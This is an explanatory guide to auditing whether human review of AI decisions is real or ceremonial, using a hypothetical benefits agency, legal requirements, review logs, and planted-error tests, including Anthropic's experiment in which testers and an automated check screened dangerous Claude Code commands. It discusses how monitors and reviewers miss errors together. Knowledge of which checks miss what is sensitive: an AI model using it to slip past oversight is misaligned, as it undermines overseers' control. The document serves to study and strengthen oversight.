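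**Time.** Reviewers may officially have as long as they need for each case but have daily targets that leave them only 4.2 minutes. Something similar happened in Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019. Software compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records and produced debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. According to the EDPS, investigations found that many employees processed notices without proper review.

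**Independent evidence.** A link to the original documents helps only if reviewers have time to open it. An explanation written by the AI can't replace those documents, and it can make reviewers' decisions worse. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. When software gave them a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation, their choices became significantly less accurate. Written cases leave out much of what a doctor learns from meeting a patient, so the effect in a clinic could differ.

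What a reviewer can do also depends on the type of software. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a document on European data protection law, distinguishes software that follows a simple decision tree from machine learning, where a computer works out the link between input and output. Organisations can generally arrange meaningful intervention for decision trees, because a reviewer can retrace each step. With machine learning, the reviewer may have to assess the case from scratch.

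**Competence.** Courts and police in Spain's Basque Country use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. Judges and officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores, and some followed them uncritically. Training would help there, but a deeper difficulty, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983, is that engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it well.

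Bainbridge's objection is weaker if the reviewer has a narrower job. A caseworker can notice that the AI has overlooked a letter about a partner moving out without being more accurate than the AI on average. The reviewer's competence therefore has to be judged against the particular errors they are supposed to catch, which is another reason to list those errors.

**Authority.** Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers had the right to override it, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. An auditor who read only the regulations would have overestimated how much control the advisers had.

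**Protection from penalty.** A promise not to discipline reviewers for overrides does little if each override counts against their productivity. Even full protection may not be enough if reviewers have absorbed their employer's priorities. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments on hiring and lending decisions with 1,400 professionals, which the EDPS also describes. Participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness even when nobody had stated those interests. The experiments concerned bias, so they are weaker evidence about whether a caseworker would correct an obvious miscalculation.

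These five conditions work best as a screen. If any is missing, the review is probably ceremonial for at least some cases, while meeting all five makes a real review possible but doesn't guarantee it.

### Two yardsticks of success

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and describe three increasingly demanding ways to reduce them. In handover, people take over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, they find inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, they rely on the AI when it is right and step in when it is wrong, up to the point where people and AI together outperform either alone.

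This suggests two yardsticks. Oversight meets the AI-alone yardstick if people and AI together do better than the AI would alone. It meets the people-alone yardstick if together they do no worse than the same people would alone. An agency can measure how well those people do alone by having them decide some claims without the AI.

The AI-alone yardstick is harder to meet than it looks. Let c be the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers stop, and f the false alarm rate, the share of correct ones that they wrongly reject. Assume that reviewers reach the right answer whenever they stop a wrong recommendation, and a wrong answer whenever they reject a correct one. The number of wrong decisions a day at the agency is then

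30(1 − c) + 970f

The AI alone would make 30, so review reduces errors only if 970f is less than 30c, or roughly

f < 0.031c

By this count, a team that caught every error would still do more harm than good if it rejected more than about 3 per cent of the correct recommendations. This limit falls as the AI improves, to about 0.3 per cent if the AI is wrong only three times in 1,000.

The yardsticks can also lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose two other offices, East and West, use an AI with the same error rate as the agency's. East's reviewers catch 5 of the 30 errors and wrongly change 15 correct recommendations, while West's catch 10 errors and wrongly change 5 correct recommendations.

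| Wrong decisions per 1,000 | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 30 | 30 |
| People alone | 60 | 20 |
| People and AI together | 40 | 25 |
| Better than the AI alone? | No | Yes |
| No worse than people alone? | Yes | No |

East would make fewer errors without the review, while West's staff would do better without the AI. East's managers could truthfully report that decisions had improved since the AI arrived, but the reviewers deserve none of the credit. If they signed everything unread, East would make 30 errors instead of 40 and would pass the people-alone yardstick by a wider margin. Testing whether the reviewers improve accuracy requires the AI-alone yardstick, because the people-alone yardstick shows only whether the AI has left claimants worse off.

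Both counts weight all errors equally, which is often wrong. If East's reviewers stopped five wrongful evictions and introduced fifteen small miscalculations, most people would want to keep the reviewers. An agency has to decide in advance how much worse one kind of error is than another.

### Oversight for reasons other than accuracy

Some oversight would be worth having even if it never improved a decision. A claimant whose rent money stops may want an official who will listen, explain the decision and answer for it, even if the AI rarely makes mistakes. People likewise expect elected representatives to vote on taxes because voters can remove them from office, not because they are the best at forecasting revenue. By this standard, East's reviewers could serve a purpose even if they failed to make decisions more accurate.

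This kind of oversight can also be ceremonial. It is real only if the official knows the reasons for the decision and can change it, and someone holds her to account for what she does. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that give people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. Under such arrangements, the reviewer's signature mainly protects the director, who can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

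Accountability is also a convenient excuse for oversight that fails to catch errors. A committee that has missed every serious error can say afterwards that its purpose was to reassure the public. The agency should therefore write down what the oversight is for before anyone tests it, and expect a separate test for each purpose it claims.

### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including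 decisions on eligibility for public benefits. Neither article sets a minimum review time or a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, restricts any decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The United Kingdom kept this wording in its own version, which is quoted in *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London's Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI). Where the law allows such a decision, the person can generally obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. Those rights do not depend on how often the system is wrong, so they protect accountability as well as accuracy.

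The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, says in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (automated decision-making) that a decision is "solely" automated when it involves no meaningful human involvement. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown their intervention to be much more than symbolic, and treated the decisions as automated.

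In another example, from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a recruiting manager uses software that rates candidates red, amber or green. He was trained to review every score, but he concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated. So the same person, using the same software, can give some people a real review and others a ceremonial one. A benefits agency should therefore examine refusals separately from awards, because an average over all claims could hide the difference.

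Article 22 does not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, so an organisation has a reason to add a person and call the involvement meaningful. California's rules for businesses, which take effect on 1 January 2027, create a similar incentive but define the required involvement more precisely. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, weigh it against other relevant information, and have the power to decide otherwise.

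Colorado starts from the opposite assumption. Its law on automated decisions covers public benefits, among other fields, and applies when an AI output "materially influences" a decision. The state's Attorney General adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Their central provision, quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), presumes that a system's score, rank or recommendation about a person influenced the outcome if the organisation reviewed it before or during the decision.

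An organisation can rebut the presumption by showing that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. It can also point to decisions that differed from the output. In the rules' example, a hiring manager sees each candidate's AI score but also reads work samples and holds interviews. The presumption still applies, but the manager can probably rebut it by documenting that review, while a manager who simply hires the top name on the list cannot.

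The EDPS had similarly recommended in 2025 that organisations presume a decision to be automated wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. This presumption is useful because the organisation holds the records and would have to produce them. Departures from the AI's output are the weakest item on Colorado's list, though, because reviewers could create them by changing trivial details, and honest reviewers would have few reasons to depart from the output of a very accurate AI.

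Three of these laws name conditions for a real review, and they can be set against the five above.

| Condition | EU AI Act | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Not specified | Not specified | Time reasonably necessary |
| Independent evidence | Not specified | Any other relevant information | Substantial information besides the output |
| Competence | Competence and training | Can interpret and use the output | Subject-matter expertise |
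| Authority | Can override and stop the system | Can make or change the decision | Can conduct her own review |
| Protection from penalty | Not specified | Not specified | Not on Staney's list |

Colorado also gives people a right to ask for human review after an unfavourable decision. Staney reports that the organisation must finish this review within 45 days and that AI "may not assist" in it, which directly addresses the problem of evidence that comes from the AI. But an August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), granted the right only as far as was "commercially reasonable", and the adopted rules specify when companies can decline a request, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

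The August draft also required organisations to tell people what part any human reviewer had played. One of its model notices, for an employee refused a promotion, states that two people reviewed the automated decision. An employer could send the same notice whether they spent an hour or ten seconds on the case, so this kind of disclosure doesn't show how thorough the review was.

For now, the Colorado rules are more useful as a checklist than as a threat, because it may be some time before anyone tests them in practice. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Staney wrote on 3 December 2026 that the rules were adopted but not yet final, and that a court order had put enforcement on hold until two weeks after a ruling in a challenge by the AI company xAI. The case began in April, when xAI sued over the law's predecessor (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).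 Even once enforcement begins, only the Attorney General can bring a case, and organisations have 60 days to correct a violation. The Attorney General has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, criticises that phrase as undefined and not binding.

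### The agency's statement of function

None of these laws specifies how many errors the benefits agency's reviewers should catch, so the agency has to decide for itself. Its statement might read as follows.

| Matter | The agency's commitment |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Fewer wrong decisions than the AI would make alone, and an official who can explain each decision to the claimant |
| Errors to catch | At least 20 of the 30 wrong recommendations a day, with wrongful refusals counted separately |
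| False alarms | No more than 10 of the 970 correct recommendations a day |
| Decisions reviewers can change | Eligibility, amount and start date, without a manager's permission |
| Speed | Before any payment or letter goes out; a reviewer can hold a difficult claim for five working days, and existing payments continue meanwhile |
| When a reviewer says no | Her decision takes effect, and the override does not count against her daily target |
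| When the same fault recurs | After ten overrides for one fault, the director must correct the software or suspend it for that type of claim within two working days |

The figures are illustrative, but if the agency broke either commitment, someone could show that it had. If the reviewers met both targets exactly, they would miss 10 errors and introduce 10, leaving 20 wrong decisions a day instead of 30.

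The agency can also use the statement to spot a problem before any testing begins. Thorough checks of 140 claims a day could stop 20 errors only if at least one in seven of the chosen claims were wrong, which is nearly five times the average rate. The reviewers would have to be good at picking out suspicious claims, or able to find most errors in 4.2 minutes per claim. If they can do neither, the agency needs more reviewers or fewer recommendations a day.

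## Second step: read the records of approvals, time and reasons

The benefits agency can start checking its reviewers against its statement without asking them to do anything new. Its software already logs every sign-off: who opened the claim, when she opened and signed it, whether she changed the AI's recommendation, what reason she typed, and whether she passed the claim to someone else. An auditor can read a year of these entries in a few days and see how reviewers worked before they knew anyone would study their work.

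The log doesn't record whether each recommendation was right. Most of the difficulty in interpreting it comes from that gap.

### Why an approval rate proves little

The approval rate is the share of AI outputs that reviewers accept unchanged. Suppose the agency's rate is 98 per cent and it handles 1,000 recommendations a day. Reviewers then override 20 a day. Such a high rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because the value of those overrides depends on which cases they are in.

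The AI makes 30 wrong recommendations a day. If all 20 overrides are of wrong recommendations, the catch rate is 20 ÷ 30, or 67 per cent. If reviewers choose which recommendations to override at random, only 3 per cent of the overrides, or 0.6 a day, are of wrong recommendations, and the catch rate is 2 per cent.

More generally, if h of the 20 overrides hit real errors, the reviewers miss 30 − h errors and spoil 20 − h correct recommendations. The number of wrong decisions a day is then

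(30 − h) + (20 − h) = 50 − 2h

| Overrides that hit a real error | Catch rate | Correct recommendations rejected | Wrong decisions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 33% | 10 | 30 |
| 0.6 (random) | 2% | 19.4 | 48.8 |

The AI alone would make 30 wrong decisions. The same approval rate could therefore come from a review that removes two thirds of these errors or from one that increases the number of errors by more than half.

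The approval rate does limit how many errors reviewers can catch, because each catch requires an override. At a rate of 99.5 per cent, they make five overrides a day and so catch at most 17 per cent of errors. The agency promised to catch at least 20 errors a day with no more than 10 false alarms. To keep both promises, its reviewers must make between 20 and 40 overrides a day, which puts the approval rate between 96 and 98 per cent. A rate outside that range would show that they had broken at least one promise, but they could also break both at a rate inside it.

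Even this limited use requires an estimate of the AI's error rate, which must come from outside the log. If the AI improved until only three of the 1,000 recommendations a team reviewed each day were wrong, a perfect team would approve 99.7 per cent of them. A manager who responded by setting a quota of 20 overrides a day would force the team to reject 17 correct recommendations.

### Two kinds of sign-off in one product

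An approval rate is more informative when compared with another rate from the same people. Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In its manual mode it asks permission before running a command, and it sometimes presents a plan for the user to approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of plans.

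On its own, the 97 per cent approval rate for commands is as ambiguous as the agency's 98 per cent, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands. The figure for plans helps to interpret it because it comes from users of the same product, working with the same AI. If they approved commands because they trusted the AI in everything, or because they lacked the confidence to object, they would presumably approve nearly all the plans too, but they rejected plans 13 times as often.

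That leaves two main explanations. Many users may click through the prompts without reading them, as Anthropic suspects. Or plans may deserve rejection more often, since a user may send back a reasonable plan to get a better one, while a command that lists the files in a folder is hardly ever wrong. Comparing two kinds of sign-off helps to rule out explanations about the people, but not about what they were asked to approve. A stricter comparison would match requests of similar risk and calculate both rates separately for each user, so that a few heavy users could not dominate the result.

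Users' settings are further evidence. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users, who work with Claude Code by typing in a text window, had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all approval prompts bypassed.

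These settings also affect what the approval rate means, because commands that run under a rule never produce a prompt and so aren't counted in the 97 per cent. If users had exempted only the safest commands, the remaining prompts would be riskier than average and would deserve more rejections. If they had exempted nearly everything, the rate would cover only a small part of what the AI does.

Such rules can be a legitimate form of oversight. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can oversee an AI agent by setting limits before it acts, because approving each step would defeat the purpose of having an agent. A rule that allows a tool for tidying up code fits this description well. But the proposal also requires the person to specify when the agent must ask for help, inspect its work afterwards and revise the rules. Permission to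 run any Python program sets hardly any limit. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that many users wrote these blanket rules for convenience, and that the rules covered the commands most capable of causing damage.

Anthropic published the August figures while replacing most of the prompts with an automatic check, so it had a reason to present manual approval as weak. This matters more for its interpretation of the figures than for the counts.

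The benefits agency could compare how often the same reviewers override the AI's refusals and its awards. If they change many refusals but almost no awards, they may be approving the awards without checking them properly, or the AI may make more mistakes when it refuses. The auditor would then know which claims to examine first.

### Time spent and time needed

A thorough check of a sixty-page claim takes about half an hour, and the agency's reviewers have an average of 4.2 minutes for each. That average can hide different ways of working. Suppose two reviewers each sign 100 claims in seven hours. One may spend 4.2 minutes on every claim, while the other spends 30 minutes on each of ten claims and 80 seconds on each of the other 90. The second reviewer may catch more errors if she is good at choosing the ten, so an auditor needs the full spread of times and a list of the claims that took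 longest.

Very short review times are the strongest evidence a log can provide that oversight is ceremonial. A reviewer who signs a sixty-page claim six seconds after opening it has not read it in that time. She may have read the documents the day before or in another program, or the decision may depend on a single date. These explanations become less plausible if hundreds of claims follow the same pattern.

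Long times prove less because a claim can stay open on the screen while the reviewer is at lunch. They are also easy to fake. If managers set a minimum of four minutes, reviewers who want to sign quickly can leave the claim open and do something else.

One well-documented case of very short reviews comes from American health insurance and predates the current generation of AI. In March 2023 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported, based on internal records, that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They used a system that compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for it, and flagged any mismatch. Former employees said that the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

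Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care.

Whether 1.2 seconds is too short depends on what the doctor is supposed to do. A person can confirm in about a second that two codes do not match. But many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and regulators told ProPublica that they expect the doctor to examine the patient's records and use medical expertise. That takes longer than 1.2 seconds. The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna members later sued the company in federal court in California. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable" and said that it used the technology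 to check the coding of standard, low-cost procedures.

A military case involves much higher stakes but weaker evidence. According to Fortune (2024), the Israeli military had been using Lavender, an AI-based system, to identify people in Gaza as targets for assassination. The Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of the system in April 2024. One source told them that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp" and that they normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing. According to the summary in Longreads (2024), the officers used that time mainly to make sure the target was male, and the army did not require them to examine the raw intelligence.

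The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) noted that the investigation put Lavender's error rate at 10 per cent. Checking the target's sex could catch an error only if Lavender had marked a woman, so even a perfectly attentive officer would have missed most cases in which it had wrongly identified a man as a militant.

The military disputed this account, saying that Lavender's data were only advisory and that people made the key decisions. It said in a reply quoted by The Conversation that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. Both accounts could be accurate, because an army can require an independent examination that some officers reduce to 20 seconds. The 20-second figure comes from an unnamed person's description of their own routine, and only a log of review times could show how typical it was.

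### Comparing reviewers, hours and months

Each of the agency's ten reviewers makes about two overrides a day, which is too few to judge anyone on a single day's log. A reviewer who overrides 2 per cent of her claims will have no overrides on about one day in eight by chance alone. Over 20 working days she should make about 40, and the total would usually vary by chance between 28 and 52. If one reviewer has 5 and another has 90, the auditor should find out why.

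The two reviewers' rates may differ only because they handle different claims. One may deal mainly with pensioners whose circumstances rarely change, and the other with self-employed people whose income varies every month. The agency can rule this out by assigning claims at random for a few weeks. Even then, the log would not show which of them was the better reviewer, because 90 overrides could come from careful reading or from needless suspicion. Similar rates across all ten reviewers would not be reassuring either, since they could all be equally inattentive.

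Cigna's managers also compared reviewers, using a monthly scorecard that showed doctors how many of these cases they had handled. In the first two months of 2022, one doctor denied 121,000 claims, another more than 80,000 and a third more than 63,000. At 1.2 seconds each, 121,000 denials take about 40 hours. We can't tell from these totals which doctor was strictest, because they leave out the claims each doctor approved. But they do show what managers chose to count. An auditor should check what managers count elsewhere too, because a scorecard that lists only completed cases gives a reviewer no credit for spending longer on a difficult one.

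Reviewers may also become less attentive as the day goes on. The ten reviewers together make about 400 overrides a month. If these were spread evenly over the seven-hour day, each hour's monthly total would be about 57, and chance would usually keep it between about 42 and 72. If reviewers made 90 overrides in the first hour and 25 in the last, tiredness would be one plausible cause. In an Anthropic experiment, paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. But reviewers may also tackle the most suspicious claims first, or the software may put complicated claims at the top of the queue. Shuffling the queue would help distinguish tiredness from these other explanations, provided that reviewers work through it in order.

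Trends over months are harder to interpret because the AI changes too. In its earlier article, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93 per cent of prompts. In August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent. Users may have become less careful, the assistant may have proposed fewer bad commands, or different people may have been using it.

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) expect operators to pay less attention as AI agents prove useful. Drawing on a literature review and 14 expert interviews, they conclude that operators review outputs less critically and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. They argue that detecting this requires monitoring how people respond to the AI as well as what the AI does. Their evidence is expert judgement rather than measurement, but it supports keeping logs long enough to see a slow change. The agency should record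 each software update alongside the approval rate to make the trend easier to interpret.

### Reasons and escalations

Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that people who use AI for important decisions justify those decisions in their own words. The most useful reasons mention something that the AI's summary left out. If a reviewer writes that a letter on page 43 shows the partner moving out in March, she has almost certainly opened the file, and an auditor can check page 43. A reason that only repeats the AI's draft is not evidence that she opened the file.

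Identical reasons on hundreds of claims may mean that reviewers are pasting text without thinking, or that the agency has trained them to use standard wording, which helps claimants and appeal tribunals understand decisions. Fluent and varied reasons have become weaker evidence of thought, since a reviewer can ask an AI to write them. The auditor should therefore look for facts they can check against the documents, and give little weight to style.

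A reviewer escalates a claim by passing it to a supervisor or specialist instead of deciding it alone. The agency handles about 20,000 claims a month, so it would be odd if none were difficult enough to escalate. If the records show no escalations, reviewers may not recognise difficult claims, or may fear looking slow. But they may also settle hard questions by asking a colleague at the next desk, which leaves no record. A high number of escalations is just as ambiguous, because it can reflect either careful judgement or reluctance to take responsibility.

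What happens after escalations or overrides often reveals more than how many there were. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest checking whether reviewers could change outcomes. For the agency, this means comparing the reviewer's decision with the payment the claimant received. The records can also show whether the director acted on recurring faults as the agency promised, even if nobody knows whether the overrides were right. If reviewers have corrected the same fault 60 times and the software has not changed, the director has ignored their corrections.

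### When overriding costs more than approving

A low override rate means less if overriding takes more work than approving. An auditor can measure the difference by processing one approval and one override and noting the clicks, minutes and signatures each requires. If an approval takes one click and an override takes ten minutes of typing, each override uses up the time for more than two other claims. Reviewers would then have a reason to sign drafts they only suspect are wrong. Some extra effort is defensible because claimants and managers need to know why a person departed from a recommendation that is usually right. The agency could make the effort more equal by also requiring short reasons for a random sample of approvals.

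The algorithm that Polish job centres used until 2019 shows how discouraging changes can distort a log. It was a simple points system, not modern AI, that chose each person's category from the answers to 24 questions. To change the category, an adviser had to type a justification, and the software warned that it recorded all such changes. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, cites official figures showing that advisers changed only 0.58 per cent of the classifications.

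The same figures show that 49.3 per cent of advisers had changed a category at least once. This fits the low override rate of 0.58 per cent, because each adviser had an average of 234 unemployed people to deal with, and 0.58 per cent of 234 is between one and two.

The computer may have decided less than the approval and time records suggest, because advisers used their own judgement at a stage that the log of overrides did not cover. The approval rate was above 99 per cent, and in December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question that the adviser had to fill in. But advisers decided how to put each question and which of the set answers came closest to what the person had said. Homelessness, for example, was not on the list of obstacles to finding work, so an adviser might tick "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Such choices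 could change the score, and with it the category.

Advisers also differed in how much they relied on the result. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from the German internet research institute HIIG, reports that many treated the computer as the final decision-maker, while others used it as one part of a broader assessment. Some adjusted the category to suit what the unemployed person wanted. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) likewise found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to correct it openly, and sometimes worked around it.

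So the override rate probably understated how much influence the advisers had. That is a poor defence of the arrangement, though, because nobody can review the reasons for a hidden adjustment. The unemployed person could not see which answers the adviser had ticked and had no right to appeal against the category. An auditor at the benefits agency should therefore count overrides and also compare what staff typed into the system with the claimant's documents.

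The Polish government had promoted the system as objective and standardised, but by January 2018, according to HIIG, it acknowledged some problems and planned to change it. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that in an official evaluation, 44 per cent of job-centre staff called the tool useless in their everyday work. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that the legislation behind the system violated the constitution, and a year later the government decided to stop using it. The system ended because activists and the country's human rights commissioner challenged its legal basis, not because of its low override rate.

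### Two offices with the same log

Suppose two more benefits offices each receive 1,000 recommendations a day and approve 99.7 per cent of them. At North, the AI is wrong three times a day, and attentive reviewers catch all three errors. At South, it is wrong 30 times a day, and inattentive reviewers override three recommendations roughly at random. North makes no wrong decisions, while South makes about 33 a day.

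Both logs show three overrides a day. If North's claims are simple, its review times may be as short as South's and its reasons as repetitive. South's reviewers can type a plausible reason for each override, whether or not it was justified. Reviewers may approve most outputs unchanged because the AI is good or because the review is ceremonial, and Kasneci and Kasneci warn against confusing the two.

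Complaints and appeals would eventually expose some of South's errors, but mostly the wrongful refusals. A more detailed log would not solve the problem either, since it would still record only what the reviewers did. To tell North from South, someone has to know the right answer to at least some of the claims before the reviewers see them.

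## Third step: plant errors and count how many are caught

A planted error is a known mistake that an auditor puts into the review queue without telling the reviewers which case contains it. Suppose an auditor plants 60 wrong recommendations at each of the two offices with identical logs. North's attentive reviewers would stop most of them, while South's would approve nearly all. The share of planted errors that reviewers stop is a direct estimate of their catch rate, which can't be calculated from logs. Kasneci and Kasneci include this measure among the indicators they recommend for exposing fictional human oversight.

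### Fake weapons in airport X-rays

Airport security has used this method for more than 25 years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the aviation regulator was introducing threat image projection at American checkpoints. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspicious item, the machine immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without the fake image, because the bag could also contain a real weapon.

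Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners had seen at a European airport over four years. The X-ray machines added a fake item to 2.9 per cent of bags, and the screeners knew about these tests. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people went through security with real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners who caught more planted images also caught more real items, so the planted test measures something relevant to the job. A screener whose planted score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 per cent better odds of passing a covert test.

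However, the screeners caught a smaller share of the real items (79 per cent) than of the planted images. Some planted images are too easy. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 planted images, and 34 per cent looked unrealistic. In some, the fake item seemed to pass through another object. Others showed an item where no terrorist would have put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 per cent of the images of loose items in a tray but only 8 per cent of the images of bags. Planted errors are therefore more useful for comparing people, or the same people over time, than for predicting exactly how many real threats they will stop.

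### The procedure at the benefits agency

The agency's statement of function counts wrongful refusals separately, so the auditor plants 30 wrongful refusals and 30 wrong awards. She copies the kinds of mistake found in successful appeals, complaints and earlier overrides, so that the test covers errors the AI really makes.

Some of the planted errors should be omissions, because checkers often miss what isn't there. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewing systems. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions of information. People may have the same weakness. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos and caught 51 per cent of the planted errors in which the AI reported something absent, but 40 per cent of those in which it overlooked something present.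 At the agency, a suitable planted error would be a summary that leaves out the letter about the claimant's partner moving out.

To make the planted cases realistic, the auditor can take closed claims for which the agency knows the right answer, change the names and dates, and attach a draft decision containing one error. Because reviewers never see the claimant, the auditor can prepare the whole file in advance and ask an experienced caseworker whether anything looks odd. This is harder at an airport checkpoint, where the screener can see the real bag, so the computer has to add a fake item to that bag's image within moments. For checked luggage, which the screener sees only on a screen, airports can also prepare the whole image in advance.

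The planted errors should also range from subtle to blatant. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test with errors of graded severity, in which almost every AI reviewer caught more of the blatant ones. A single average over easy and hard errors mostly depends on the mix the auditor chose.

She then adds three plants a day to the ordinary queue, at random times, for 20 working days, so each of the ten reviewers gets six. If an organisation lets its AI choose which cases a person sees, the plants must go in before that choice. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) makes this point about AI companies, where AI monitors pass suspicious activity to people and a flaw the monitors miss may never reach a human reviewer. It proposes that companies publish the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the reviewers.

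No planted decision may take effect. The auditor keeps a list of planted decisions outside the reviewers' software, and the payment system discards any decision on that list after the reviewer signs it. The auditor should test this block before reviewers see any planted decisions. Altering the drafts of live claims would be more realistic, but if the block failed, a real person could lose their rent money.

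A catch counts only if the reviewer changes the decision. A caseworker who types "check household?" in the notes and then signs has let the error through. In *EduPanel*, the experts' disagreement with the AI hardly affected whether they revised their own ratings. They revised 21 per cent of them where the AI had made a planted error and 17 per cent where it was right.

Finally, the agency should tell its staff that it runs these tests, but not when. Ten people who share an office would soon find out anyway, and secret tests would give them good reason to distrust the results. Reviewers who know about the tests may read more carefully, so the measured catch rate is likely to be higher than the usual one, which makes a bad result more convincing.

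### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested how carefully people read Claude Code's permission prompts by planting dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so no dangerous command ran.

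The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated check, which uses an AI model to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110.

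| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check alone stops 937 of 1,053 commands, or 89.0 per cent. The check and a person together stop 943, or 89.6 per cent. The remaining 110, about 10 per cent, get past both. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* recommends that companies publish this last figure.

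The person adds so little partly because the person and the check tend to miss the same commands. Testers stopped 15 per cent of the commands that the check blocked but only 5 per cent (6 of 116) of those it allowed. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have stopped about 16 of those 116. A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. In Litvak's test, the best single system found 71 of the 100 planted errors, but all the systems together found 93.

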